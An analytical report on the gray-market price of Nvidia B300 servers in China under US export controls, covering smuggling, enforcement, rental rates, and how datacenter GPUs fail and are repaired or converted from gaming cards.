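Both arguments can be right about the facts, because controls can raise the price of servers and reduce their number without keeping every one out of China. The availability argument is weakest in its first step, which counts a single B300 in Shenzhen as a failure of the controls. A company may be able to find one server, but 10,000 would cost 220 billion yuan ($33 billion) at November prices, and no dealer could deliver them.

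Export controls block some sales before the hardware reaches the gray market. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes a group that, according to US prosecutors, ordered 750 servers in October 2023, 600 of them with restricted chips. One company's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. A reporter counting offers in Shenzhen would miss this effect because the servers never got there.

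The scarcity argument is weakest in its fourth step, because US export controls are only one of the things limiting Chinese buyers' access to Nvidia chips. The Chinese government also blocks some of them, and Nvidia can't make enough for everyone else. The argument also doesn't show that a rising price means the controls are getting tighter, though people often use it to claim this.

High prices also give people a reason to get around the controls. In July 2025, when the premium on a B200 server was about 50 percent, Tom's Hardware calculated that sellers could make more than $100,000 on each. Greg Thomas, whose company ChainSentry monitors gray markets in semiconductors, told Gerut that the controls had created artificial scarcity and that "the money is just too good". If enforcement stays the same, a higher premium should attract more smugglers, which limits how far the price can rise.

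### Why the price alone is not enough

Suppose that at a price of P million yuan per server, Chinese companies want to buy 300 − 25P servers a month and smugglers are willing to supply 50P. Supply equals demand at 4 million yuan, with 200 servers sold a month. Suppose also that 4 million yuan is the US price plus Chinese tax, so without export controls anyone in China could import a server for that amount.

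Now the price rises to 7 million yuan. The table shows three possible causes.

| What changes | Price (million yuan) | Servers sold per month | Servers that buyers want at 4 million yuan but don't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 | 200 | 0 |
| Smugglers need 4.5 million yuan more for each server | 7 | 125 | 75 |
| Companies want 225 more servers a month at every price | 7 | 350 | 75 |
| Smugglers need 3 million yuan more, and companies want 75 more servers | 7 | 200 | 75 |

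Someone who knows only the price can't tell whether sales have fallen by more than a third, risen by three-quarters or stayed the same. The last column is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the price difference. Each extra million yuan prevents 25 purchases, so an extra 3 million prevents 75.

A large gap between Chinese and US prices is therefore evidence of unmet demand, whatever caused it. If demand grows, the controls can deny Chinese companies more servers than before even as more servers reach them, in which case both arguments are correct.

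The example assumes that Nvidia could sell any number of servers at the US price, but new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to supply-chain sources cited by Stan. Without controls, Chinese orders would lengthen that wait or raise the price for everyone, so Chinese companies would not get all the servers they want now.

### Quantities, waiting times and rents

Knowing how many servers enter China would settle most of the question, but the best estimates stop at the end of 2025, just before the big price rise. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 159,000 H100s in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. The uncertainty ranges for the two years overlap, but if the middle estimates are about right, the flow tripled. At the end of 2025, a B300 server cost only about 15 percent more in China than in the United States, which suggests that supply had kept up with demand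 until then.

Waiting times can help show whether supply has fallen, since blocked shipments should make buyers wait longer. The B300 delivery times that Li Ling gave Caijing fell from 8–12 weeks in early August 2026 to 4–8 weeks in September, even though the price rose. This is only one intermediary's account, but it is some evidence against a sudden interruption in supply having driven up the price that month. By early December, resellers in Shenzhen said they had no B300s left to deliver, which is better evidence of a shortage.

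Even the September delivery time was much shorter than the wait for a B300 server ordered outside China two months later. Buyers in China may therefore be paying part of the premium for faster delivery. An American company that needed a server next month might also have to pay well above the usual price.

Rents help separate demand for computing from the other factors in a server's price. Outside China, B300 rents rose about 70 percent between November 2025 and the end of October 2026. The same percentage rise would have taken the Chinese server price from 4 million yuan to about 6.8 million, but it was 18.7 million in early November 2026. Worldwide growth in demand could therefore explain a good part of the increase up to April, when a server cost 7 million yuan, but only a small part of the increase after that.

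This calculation has its own weakness, because Chinese companies were renting many GPUs abroad, which helped raise those rents. It also can't identify a surge in demand specific to buying inside China.

### What else is in the price

Smugglers have to recover the cost of the servers they lose to seizures. If each server costs C and officials seize a share q of them, the rest must sell for at least C / (1 − q) to break even. At a cost of $550,000 and with one server in ten seized, the break-even price is about $611,000. Officials would have had to seize 46 percent of shipments for seizures alone to explain the April price of $1.025 million, and 83 percent to explain the November price of $3.3 million. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that investigators and journalists detect only about a quarter of all diversion, often after earlier shipments have got through, so seizures must account for a fairly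 small part of the price.

The people involved also want to be paid for the risk of prison, which is harder to calculate. That risk was growing in 2026. According to Gerut, Congress approved an extra $44 million for BIS to fight illegal technology exports, and the Trump administration asked for enough money to double the export-control workforce.

Intermediaries also raise the price. If five in a row each added 5 percent, the last buyer would pay about 28 percent more. But the small brokers in Caijing's article hoped to make much less than 5 percent. One of them, Zhang Yilin, said he arranged transport for two B300 servers from Japan in March and April and thought 10,000 yuan per server would be a fair share. He later learned that the pair was worth more than 10 million yuan in Shenzhen. Most of the profit seems to go to whoever owns a server while its price is rising.

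Higher memory prices make servers more expensive everywhere, so they can explain only a little of the price difference between two countries. They may also have affected Chinese demand. One trader told the Financial Times that rising component costs had made it harder to move away from Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware.

Hoarding may matter more. The price for immediate delivery in Shenzhen rose from about 15 million yuan in September to 17 million on October 10, so an owner who waited a few weeks gained about 2 million yuan. Holding servers back worsens the shortage now but adds to supply later. The price could therefore be very high while many B300s sit in warehouses, and it could fall quickly if their owners began to doubt it would keep rising.

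Expected changes in export rules affect prices before they take effect. A dealer who expects Washington to make servers harder to get will ask for more today, while the prospect of looser rules can push prices down. 方 reports that President Trump has said the United States may allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once newer hardware is available. Such sales could reduce what someone who pays 22 million yuan for a B300 server now can resell it for in 2029.

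### The H20 restriction of April 2025

The Next Web (2026) reports that the license requirement of April 9, 2025 left Nvidia unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and cost it another $4.5 billion in unwanted stock and purchase commitments. According to Fortune (2025), analysts put H20 shipments to China at $12 billion in 2024, or about $3 billion a quarter.

The price of B200 servers fell from more than 4 million yuan in May to between 3 and 3.5 million by July, even though losing this much legal supply should have raised the price of other Nvidia hardware. Washington had not loosened the controls, so price alone is an unreliable measure of how strict they are.

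The supply of smuggled servers had grown in the meantime. US prosecutors allege that $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China in April and May of that year. In *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a reprinted Financial Times investigation, one distributor compared the trade to a seafood market. The B200 was also new to China in May, and the first units of a new product often sell for more.

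The US decision in July to allow H20 sales to China again may have contributed to the fall in price. Epoch AI believes it reduced demand for gray-market chips at first, while DIGITIMES found that demand for the B200, H100 and H200 was still strong. Growing supply explains the fall better, since the price had most likely begun to drop before the July decision.

The smuggled chips made up for only some of what China lost, though in raw computing power they more than replaced a normal quarter's imports. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion of sales that the Financial Times found to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. By the same measure, a normal quarter's imports of $3 billion worth of H20s come to about 37,000.

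But memory speed often matters more for running finished models. That $3 billion would have bought roughly 245,000 H20s. A B200 reads its memory about twice as fast as an H20, so even if all 24,000 smuggled chips had been B200s, they would have matched only about 48,000 H20s, or a fifth of the normal quarterly supply, a loss that could not be seen in the price of B200 servers.

### The charges of March 2026

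The price of a B300 server rose from just over 4 million yuan after the February 2026 holiday to about 7 million in April. Four sources told Pan and colleagues that prices had been climbing since early in the year but rose sharply once the gray market came under pressure. The sources linked the scarcity to the prosecution of a Supermicro co-founder, whom US prosecutors charged in March over an alleged scheme to divert servers to China.

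Both the timing and the size of the alleged scheme support them. Epoch AI puts the scheme at up to 141,000 H100-equivalents, about a fifth of its estimate for all smuggling through 2025. If one network handled that much, traders would have had trouble replacing it within weeks, especially when other smugglers had just seen the risks.

But several other things changed in the same months. Chinese AI companies reported enormous growth in token use, the US price of the server rose 10 percent, and the H200 did not arrive. Prosecutors also brought the case against the group that had tried to buy 750 servers. Authorities in Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations.

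B300 rents outside China probably rose about 30 percent between November 2025 and April 2026, while the purchase price in China rose 75 percent. Some of the difference must come from conditions in China, most likely tighter enforcement. How much of the increase enforcement explains is uncertain, because most of the sources who blamed it also mentioned strong demand, and none could have measured the two effects separately.

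### The stalled H200

The H200 is the clearest example of scarcity that the US government did not cause alone. It had become willing to license the chip, but Chinese customs officers blocked it, so companies that might have bought H200s legally had to look for alternatives. Pan and colleagues found that uncertainty over the H200 had helped push up the price of the B300.

ByteDance and Tencent received roughly 20,000 H200s in the summer, enough to fill about 2,500 servers. The price of a B300 server still rose from about 8 million yuan in June to more than 15 million in September. Either the deliveries were too small to hold down the price, or demand grew by more than they could meet. The chips also went to two very large companies, which did little for a start-up looking for a few machines.

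The 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong by early November would have almost as much computing power as all the chips that smugglers had brought into China through 2025. A stock that large is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from that generation in the quarter that ended in October, enough for only 120,000 H200s even at $20,000 each. Nvidia may still have owned most of the stock, or the count may be much too high.

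Even 120,000 H200s would provide a quarter of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2025. If Beijing let that many into the mainland and the B300 premium then fell sharply, the drop would have happened without any change in US controls. Part of the premium therefore reflects Chinese policy, and it is wrong to attribute all of it to Washington, as in the scarcity argument.

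### The remote access rule and the B300s for resale

The events of November 2026 provide the best test, because they affected the same chip inside and outside China at about the same time.

| Date in 2026 | Outside China | Inside China |
|---|---|---|
| October 10 | | B300 servers cost at least 17 million yuan |
| End of October | A B300 rents for $7.72 an hour | |
| November 7 to 9 | Reports of Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers | About 18.7 million yuan |
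| November 16 to 19 | BIS announces the rule, which takes effect three days later | Sales at more than 22 million yuan on November 18 |
| November 24 to 25 | Rent falls to $7.19; CNBC reports thousands of B300s for resale | Quotes of 20 to 22.7 million yuan |
| Early December | | 20 to 24 million yuan; one reseller says rents are up nearly 10 percent since mid-November |

Most of the price rise came before BIS announced the rule, so the rule can't explain it. At most, the rule explains the last increase, from 18.7 million to about 22 million yuan (18 percent). Nvidia's own limit on cloud providers may have contributed to that increase. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported on November 7 that Nvidia wanted cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. One provider objected that this would "definitely hurt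 business".

The effect is easier to see outside China. Sellers offered thousands of B300s reportedly meant for data centers with Chinese tenants, and two of CNBC's three sources attributed the surge directly to the rule, according to Stan.

The rule increased the number of B300s for sale abroad. It also increased demand for them in China, because Chinese companies that had lost access to computing abroad still needed it. If traders could have moved servers freely into China, the surplus abroad would have relieved the shortage.

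Suppose the "thousands" of chips were 4,000, enough for 500 servers. At $550,000 each, the servers would bring their owners $275 million. At the Shenzhen price, they would seem to be worth $1.65 billion. Selling 500 extra servers in Shenzhen would push the price down, so the owners could never collect that much, but even half would be three times what they could expect elsewhere.

Most owners of large data centers have good reasons to refuse that money. They are registered companies that will need more Nvidia chips, and they can sell legally to American customers who would otherwise wait six months or more. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on November 17 that demand still far exceeded supply. So a few thousand B300s are a surplus only for companies that had planned to rent them to Chinese tenants.

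Suppliers have since made the separation stricter. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes chip sellers that refuse to supply neoclouds, which rent out AI computing, if any of the capacity will go to Chinese customers. This goes well beyond the US rule and Nvidia's own limit. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia also wants to know each neocloud's customers before it allocates any chips. Malaysia has told 117 approved data center projects to comply with the US rule.

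These measures could make smuggled servers scarcer in 2027. Smugglers can draw on the B300s for resale only once. New shipments to Southeast Asia have been the main source of diverted chips, and Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four countries there. A temporary surplus abroad may therefore come just before a longer shortage in China.

### What two prices for one server mean

Traders can profit by buying servers where they are cheaper and selling them where they are more expensive, as long as the price difference exceeds the cost of moving them. That cost includes freight, tax, losses in transit and compensation for legal risk. Once the market has had time to adjust, the price difference is roughly the cost of moving one more server.

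Zhou Zijie, one of the brokers in Caijing's article, once exploited a much simpler price difference. In 2020 he hauled mask filter fabric from small workshops to factories half an hour away, where it sold for over 300,000 yuan more per ton. The trip cost very little, so a difference like that lasts only until enough people hear about it or the government steps in. People in Shenzhen have known for months that B300 servers are cheaper abroad, yet that price difference remains.

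In late 2025 the difference was small there too. A B300 server cost about $506,000 in China before value-added tax and about $500,000 in the United States. By November 18, 2026, the Chinese price before tax was about $2.9 million, which is $2.4 million above a US price of $550,000 and $1.7 million above the highest estimate of $1.2 million.

This comparison is the best support for the scarcity argument. At the end of 2025, after a year in which smugglers had brought in large numbers of chips, B300 servers sold at almost no markup before tax. This suggests that smugglers could still increase supply at little extra cost. If that had remained true, growing Chinese demand in 2026 would have drawn in more servers and raised the price only slightly. The large price difference a year later suggests that smuggling in an additional server had become much harder, and that higher demand alone does not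 explain it.

The size of that change is uncertain. Nobody has published selling prices for the B300s offered abroad, so the US price may be a poor guide to what they cost now. The Chinese price may also come from a handful of urgent purchases. And a smuggling network that could handle demand in 2025 may have been too small for demand in 2026, even if enforcement had stayed the same.

The market may not have had time to adjust either. At the delivery times dealers quoted in August and September, a server offered for resale on November 19 would reach Shenzhen between mid-December and mid-February. The steady price in the two weeks after the rule is therefore weak evidence that the servers are staying out of China. But if dealers expected hundreds to arrive in January, some would probably have cut their prices already to sell first.

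The obvious sign that the Chinese and foreign markets are converging again would be a lower Shenzhen price in completed sales of comparable machines. Chinese and foreign rents would also move closer together, instead of in opposite directions as they did in November, and dealers would have B300s in stock again. More hardware may come up for sale before February 17, 2027, when data centers that exceed the rule's limit on Chinese customers will need a license, so the months after that date will be a better test than late November.

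A smaller price difference still wouldn't prove that smuggling had recovered. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese chips, which could reduce demand for B300s and lower their price even as fewer enter China. If smuggling had recovered, servers offered for sale abroad would disappear from the market without turning up in American or European data centers, and more of them would appear in Chinese ones.

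### What a fixed budget buys

The premium means a Chinese company gets fewer machines for the same money. The table shows how many complete B300 servers 100 million yuan (about $15 million) would buy for immediate delivery, excluding installation and other costs.

| Date | Price per server (million yuan) | Servers | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 | 25 | 200 |
| April 2026 | 7 | 14 | 112 |
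| June 2026 | 8 | 12 | 96 |
| Early August 2026 | 12 | 8 | 64 |
| September 2026 | 15 | 6 | 48 |
| October 10, 2026 | 17 | 5 | 40 |
| November 18, 2026 | 22 | 4 | 32 |

At the US prices reported by Reuters, the same budget would have bought 26 to 28 servers throughout the period. In September, a Chinese buyer could have bought six servers immediately or ordered nine for later delivery at the forward price of 10.3 million yuan each, though the seller might have broken the forward contract.

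A company can get more servers for the same money by renting than by buying. At the late November rate outside China, 100 million yuan would rent 29 servers for a year, although a Chinese company may have to pay more at home and would not own the servers at the end. This helps explain why companies turned to renting when they could no longer afford to buy.

The cost also falls very unevenly. A company that bought 25 servers for 100 million yuan in late 2025 still has them, and replacing them would now cost 550 million yuan. A competitor starting today with 100 million yuan can buy only four servers.

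## How datacenter GPUs fail and how they are repaired or converted

At late-2026 prices, a Chinese company with a broken GPU has good reason to get it fixed. Nvidia does not repair restricted products, so independent workshops do the repairs. Whether they succeed depends mostly on which part of the board failed.

### The parts of a GPU board

The processor, the most valuable part, is soldered to a printed circuit board, a stiff sheet with many layers of copper wiring. The board also holds the power components. An H100 module draws up to 700 watts and its processor runs at roughly 1 volt, so these components have to supply several hundred amperes. Electronic switches called MOSFETs chop the incoming current, at 12 or 48 volts, into short pulses, and coils and capacitors smooth the pulses into a steady low voltage.

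Nearly all of this power becomes heat, which a metal heatsink or a liquid-cooled plate carries away. Connectors bring in power and data. A plug-in card has a row of contacts that fits into an expansion slot, plus a separate power plug. A module from an eight-GPU server has dense connectors on its underside that fit only a matching board.

Gaming and datacenter GPUs differ most in their memory. An RTX 5090 has sixteen separate 2 GB memory chips around its processor, and a technician can remove any one of them. The A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of thin memory chips. The 40 GB A100 has five active stacks of eight chips each, according to *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The stacks sit beside the processor in a single package, on an interposer, a slab of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit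 board.

### How often GPUs fail

The best data on GPU failure rates come from supercomputers and large training clusters. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The operators replaced four A100s that no longer started and two H100s with bad memory. That is about 0.4 percent of the A100s and 0.8 percent of the H100s per year, though two H100 failures are too few to show that H100s fail sooner.

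The evidence on memory errors is firmer. Both chips store extra check bits, which let them correct one wrong bit in a piece of data and detect two. Uncorrectable errors occurred about once every 32 years of operation per A100 and once every 10 years per H100. Most of the difference comes from the H100s' larger memory (96 GB, against 40 GB for the A100s), since their error rate per gigabyte was only about a third higher.

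After such an error, the GPU can swap the faulty row of memory for a spare one at its next reset. Each GPU can do this up to 512 times, and the H100 has no more spares than the A100 despite its larger memory. On Delta's H100s, eight of 24 attempted swaps failed. In 92 percent of cases, the GPUs still either repaired the memory or limited the damage to one program.

Companies that train large models usually count interruptions to training jobs rather than dead chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. At that rate, a single server would interrupt a job about every 14 months. GPU memory was the most common cause, at 23 percent, while faulty calculation by the processor caused only 7 percent. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the GPU memory in one server would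 interrupt a job about once every five years.

An earlier Meta training run gives a similar figure. *RangeGuard* (2026) reports that memory errors stopped the training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s 72 times in 54 days, or about once every four years per eight GPUs. Newer hardware may fail differently. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counted 17 failures in 55 days in a cluster of 504 B200s, of which five involved NVLink and only two involved memory errors.

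Many of these interruptions require no repair. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the software resolved 73 percent of failures, though at ByteDance a restart on the same hardware resolved only 23 percent. Some of the remaining failures need only a reset.

People in the Chinese trade told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, according to BNN Bloomberg. Even at five years, a fleet would need repairs to about 20 percent of its GPUs each year, many times the replacement rate on Delta. Repairers mainly see GPUs that have already broken, which may distort their estimate. Their customers also run chips around the clock for years, while Delta's GPUs were busy only about half the time.

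Heavy use probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Zhu and colleagues examined 10,693 GPUs in three American supercomputers and found no strong link between memory errors and temperature, power or utilization. Fewer than 0.53 percent of the GPUs had an uncorrectable error. But one supercomputer's error rate was over 2,500 times another's, so none of their rates is a reliable estimate for a data center in Guizhou.

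Used chips can also stay in service if someone tests them first. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, the generation before the A100, and ran it for a year after stress-testing the GPUs and removing unsuitable ones.

### A repair from diagnosis to final test

Repairs start with software because many faults don't require soldering. Nvidia's driver, the program a computer uses to control the GPU, logs errors as numbered XID codes. The table lists responses to some common codes, combined from Lablup and from Cui and colleagues.

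| XID code | Fault | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | A program used an invalid memory address | Restart the program |
| 94 | Uncorrectable memory error, limited to one program | Restart the program |
| 64 | The GPU could not swap in a spare memory row | Reset the GPU; replace it if the error keeps returning |
| 74, 145, 149 | NVLink error | Reset the GPU |
| 119 | The GPU's control processor stopped responding | Reset the GPU |
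| 79 | The computer lost contact with the GPU | Reboot the server; check the connection |

Code 79 often means the GPU is loose in its connector or that repeated heating and cooling has damaged a contact. Moving the GPU to another position is a simple way to tell whether the fault is in the GPU or the server.

If the GPU doesn't start, the technician looks for cracks, burns and missing parts, then uses a multimeter with the power off to measure the resistance between each supply line and ground. A reading far below that of a healthy board usually means a short circuit. To find the short, the technician can feed a small current into the line and watch through a thermal camera for the part that heats up.

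Replacing a bad capacitor or MOSFET takes hot air, tweezers and a new part, but the fault may have already damaged other components. A MOSFET that fails as a short circuit can send 12 volts into a processor built for about 1 volt. If that destroys the processor, replacing the MOSFET won't fix the GPU.

Datacenter cards can have equally mundane faults. 3DTested, a hardware website, describes how a small workshop called northwestrepair fixed an H200 plug-in card with a broken power connector. The technician first rearranged the small sense wires that the card uses to check its power cable, but a short circuit on the board still kept it off. He or she then disconnected one resistor to bypass the check, and the card powered on. The workshop couldn't test it further because the H200 doesn't work in an ordinary desktop computer, but the customer later confirmed that it worked.

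Faults under a chip are harder to reach. Large chips connect to the board through a grid of tiny solder balls on their underside, and one cracked ball can disable the whole card. Repairers call replacing the balls reballing. A technician heats the area until the solder melts, lifts off the chip and cleans both surfaces, then forms new balls with a stencil, realigns the chip and reheats it. Too much heat can warp the board or tear off its copper contacts, and the risk grows with the size of the chip.

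Tom's Hardware followed such a repair on an RTX 5090 with a cracked board. The card had power but did not start properly, so the technician ran a memory test, which indicated a fault in one chip. The card started after reballing, but the full repair also required running new wires across the broken copper tracks and replacing a memory chip a second time.

If a card's board can't be repaired but its processor still works, a repairer can sometimes move the processor to a donor board. Raqeem Tech's *RTX 3080 Ti Resurrected* (2026) describes how a Chinese repairer known as Brother Zhang used this method to revive a smashed gaming card with damage around the memory's power supply. Such transplants can easily go wrong. In Tom's Hardware's *Repair wizard converts an RTX 4080 into 4080 Super using BGA magic*, an experienced technician almost failed to get the rebuilt card to start.

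A repaired GPU then has to run at full load, ideally for hours and in the same kind of server its owner uses. One Shenzhen firm has a test room that holds 256 servers for this. Even a long test can miss a processor that occasionally makes arithmetic mistakes without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) warns that heavy training can expose defects in marginal chips that would pass a manufacturer's stress tests.

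Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. They now run the same piece of training several times on a suspect server and check that the results match exactly. A repair shop could do the same. A customer who trains a model could lose weeks of work to these errors, though one who runs a chatbot might never notice them.

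### Faults a small workshop cannot fix

| Fault | Can a small workshop fix it? |
|---|---|
| Fan, heatsink or old thermal paste | Yes |
| Power plug, capacitor or MOSFET | Usually, if the processor survived |
| One memory chip on a gaming card | Usually |
| Cracked board | Sometimes, with wires or a donor board |
| Bad solder joint under the processor | Sometimes, at the risk of ruining the board |
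| One faulty HBM stack | No, except by replacing the whole package |
| Damaged processor | No, except by replacing the whole package |

HBM is the main reason datacenter GPUs are harder to repair than gaming cards. Each stack has more than a thousand data connections to the processor, through solder bumps far smaller than those under a gaming card's memory chip. Assembling the processor and its stacks into a package takes specialized factory equipment, so a workshop with a hot-air station can't replace a single stack. It can only move a complete package from a dead board to a good one. If one stack fails, the buyer has probably lost the working processor too.

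Repairers can salvage a gaming card with a faulty memory channel by turning off the channel and selling the card with less memory, such as an RTX 3090 with 20 GB instead of 24, according to Tom's Hardware. This probably wouldn't work on GPUs with HBM packages, because it requires modified firmware, which an H100 would reject.

Reuters lists "GPU memory fault diagnostics and repair" among the services of Chinese workshops that mostly fix H100s. On an H100, this presumably means getting the GPU to use its spare memory rows, resoldering the GPU package, or replacing the package with a salvaged one.

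Modules from eight-GPU servers are harder to test. A repairer can try an H100 plug-in card in any suitable server, but a bare module needs a board of the right generation, with its power supply and cooling. To test a B300, the repairer needs access to a second working server, unless the customer sends the whole machine. Older modules are easier to set up. Cao and colleagues mounted their V100s on specialized boards that hold four each.

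Faults in these servers are also hard to locate because the GPUs depend on one another. On Delta's A100s, 42 percent of NVLink errors affected at least two GPUs, so the GPU that reports an error may be healthy. While one module is away for repair, the other seven are awkward to use because software usually splits a model into equal parts. *FailSafe* (2025) explains that it is hard to balance computation and memory across seven GPUs. The owner may therefore lose much more than an eighth of the server's output.

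### The repair shop that GamersNexus filmed

During its 2025 investigation, GamersNexus visited a Chinese repair shop that fixes all kinds of graphics cards, including some restricted ones. The owner also rebuilds cards with more memory for AI users. GamersNexus describes a man, apparently the owner, who considers removing and reballing a GPU no big deal.

Steve Burke told ChinaTalk that a GPU's silicon is rarely the part that fails. "It's usually a MOSFET or a capacitor that costs three cents to replace," he said. He said repair shops in China keep restricted processors in use that would otherwise drop out of the country's supply. He did not know of any shop in the United States that could modify a GPU's memory.

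Burke's remark fits gaming cards well, and perhaps A100s too. The four A100s that Delta's operators replaced would not start, which a failed power component can cause, although nobody published a diagnosis. The remark fits H100s less well, because both of the H100s that Delta replaced had memory faults inside the package, which a new three-cent part can't fix. The fleet studies can't show whether he is right, because they count errors in professionally maintained GPUs, while Burke was describing dead cards on a repairer's bench.

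### Repair, refurbishment, salvage and conversion

Repair returns a broken unit to its original function, as with the H200's power connector. Refurbishment prepares a used unit for resale, whether or not it was broken, by cleaning it, testing it and replacing worn parts. Salvage takes working parts from a unit that nobody intends to restore. Conversion rebuilds a gaming or workstation card for AI work.

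One job can involve several of these. When Brother Zhang moved a processor to a donor board, he repaired the customer's card and salvaged the donor. The rebuilt accelerator that Burke saw at a Hong Kong university apparently came from salvage.

Resale listings often don't distinguish refurbished cards from converted ones. In April 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* described operators with idle capacity who sold RTX 4090Ds, the Chinese version of the RTX 4090, for 20,000 to 40,000 yuan. The cards at those prices had 48 GB of memory, twice what Nvidia fitted, so someone had already converted them, which goes beyond the cleaning and testing involved in refurbishment.

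### How gaming cards become AI cards

The simplest conversion changes the card's shape. A high-end gaming card is often three or four slots thick, and its fans blow hot air around inside the case. A server needs cards two slots thick with a blower, a single fan that pushes air along the card and out at the back. Eight such cards fit in the space of four of the thickest gaming cards.

Chinese factories were already converting RTX 4090s for use in servers in late 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* describes workers who kept the processors and memory chips and sold the empty boards and coolers second-hand. Wccftech describes the same process for the RTX 5090. Workers test each card, remove the processor and memory, solder them to a custom board, and add a blower fan. The board's power connector is at the end, where a server's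 cables can reach it.

Adding memory requires a different circuit board. An RTX 4090 has twelve 2 GB memory chips on one side of its board, and the replacement board has room for twelve more on the other, for a total of 48 GB. HotHardware's *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB* describes how the Russian YouTuber VIK-on moved a processor and memory to such a board from Chinese modders, which came with firmware that recognizes the extra chips. The method works because the processor can already address that much memory, and Nvidia sells a 48 GB workstation card with the same type of processor.

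In September 2026, a seller on Alibaba offered an RTX 5090 with 96 GB of memory for less than $4,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*. That much memory is plausible, since the RTX Pro 6000 has 96 GB and a similar processor. But the price is suspiciously low, about a third below that of an unmodified RTX 5090 and far below what traders were asking for an RTX Pro 6000 in June. Without a test purchase, the listing is poor evidence that such cards are on sale.

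Conversion of ordinary RTX 5090s is better documented. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) summarizes an October report by Tom's Hardware on a leaked video of workers stripping the cards for AI servers. Tom's Hardware estimated that workshops convert thousands a day. Even 2,000 a day would be 730,000 a year, and one video can't show whether many workshops keep up that pace. In *RTX 5090 Cards Are Being Rebuilt for AI Server Racks* (2026), Kicevski is more cautious, writing that the video appears to show a Chinese workshop.

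### What a converted card can and cannot do

A 48 GB card can hold a trained model with 40 billion parameters at 8-bit precision, which is too large for a 24 GB card. The extra memory doesn't make the card faster. An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB a second from memory, so it produces at most 25 tokens a second for one user of that model, compared with 84 on an H100. That may be enough for a company with modest traffic.

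The cards are much less suited to training. At 16 bytes per parameter, 48 GB is enough to train a model of only about 3 billion parameters, not counting working space. Larger models need many cards, which exchange data slowly without NVLink. Conversion can't add NVLink because the processor doesn't support it.

Converted cards are probably less reliable too, although none of the fleet studies covers them. The processor and memory have been heated for soldering at least two more times, and the new board has no warranty that Nvidia would honor. Memory chips on the back of a card are also harder to cool. A future driver may not work with the modified firmware, so the owner would have to keep using an old version or wait for the modders to release a fix.

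A buyer who runs finished models can allow for this by keeping a few spare cards. Cao and colleagues did much the same with their V100s, adding 10 percent more GPUs than they needed.

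## Repair firms, their costs and their effect on the stock of chips

In China, independent workshops stand in for the warranty service that Nvidia cannot legally provide on restricted GPUs.

### The missing warranty

Nvidia's warranty on workstation cards lasts the usual three years, and the company promises to repair a faulty card or, failing that, replace it, possibly with a refurbished one. Some owners may have longer cover. *CoreWeave证实A100可服役至2029年，GPU寿命远超市场预期* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal 中华网, gives the usual GPU warranty as five years, but it is about cloud companies, which may well negotiate better terms than ordinary buyers.

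The warranty also saves time. Under its business support contracts, Nvidia can send the replacement first, and the customer then has ten days to return the faulty part. The owner of a smuggled server in Guizhou can hardly use this service, because customers must tell Nvidia when they move their hardware and shipments must be cleared for export.

Getting repairs from server makers is no easier. GIGABYTE's *Enterprise Products Warranty Information* limits the company's standard three-year warranty to products that were sold through authorized channels and have no unauthorized structural modifications. Those terms exclude most gray-market servers and would also exclude a converted card.

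Chinese companies that bought A100s legally before the ban also lost Nvidia's support, though a three-year warranty on a 2021 purchase would have run out in 2024 anyway. The loss of support matters more for newer chips. But as of December 2026, even an American owner may have no warranty left on an H100 from 2023, and independent repairers also work outside China. The Japanese firm Ekoi, for example, advertises H100 and H200 repairs on its website, *Datacenter GPU Repair*. Export controls therefore created only part of the repair business, but they give Chinese owners a reason to use it from the day a server arrives.

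### The two firms in Shenzhen

Nearly all the published figures on GPU repairs in China come from a July 2025 Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, which got most of them from two firms in Shenzhen. The firms said around a dozen small companies offered such repairs. The two firms mostly fixed H100s, along with A100s and various other chips.

The larger firm had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it started repairing AI chips in late 2024. Orders grew so quickly that its owners set up a separate company for this work. The new company repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, depending on the fault. The smaller firm used to rent out GPUs and switched to repairs in 2025. It can fix up to 200 a month and charges about 10 percent of the GPU's original price.

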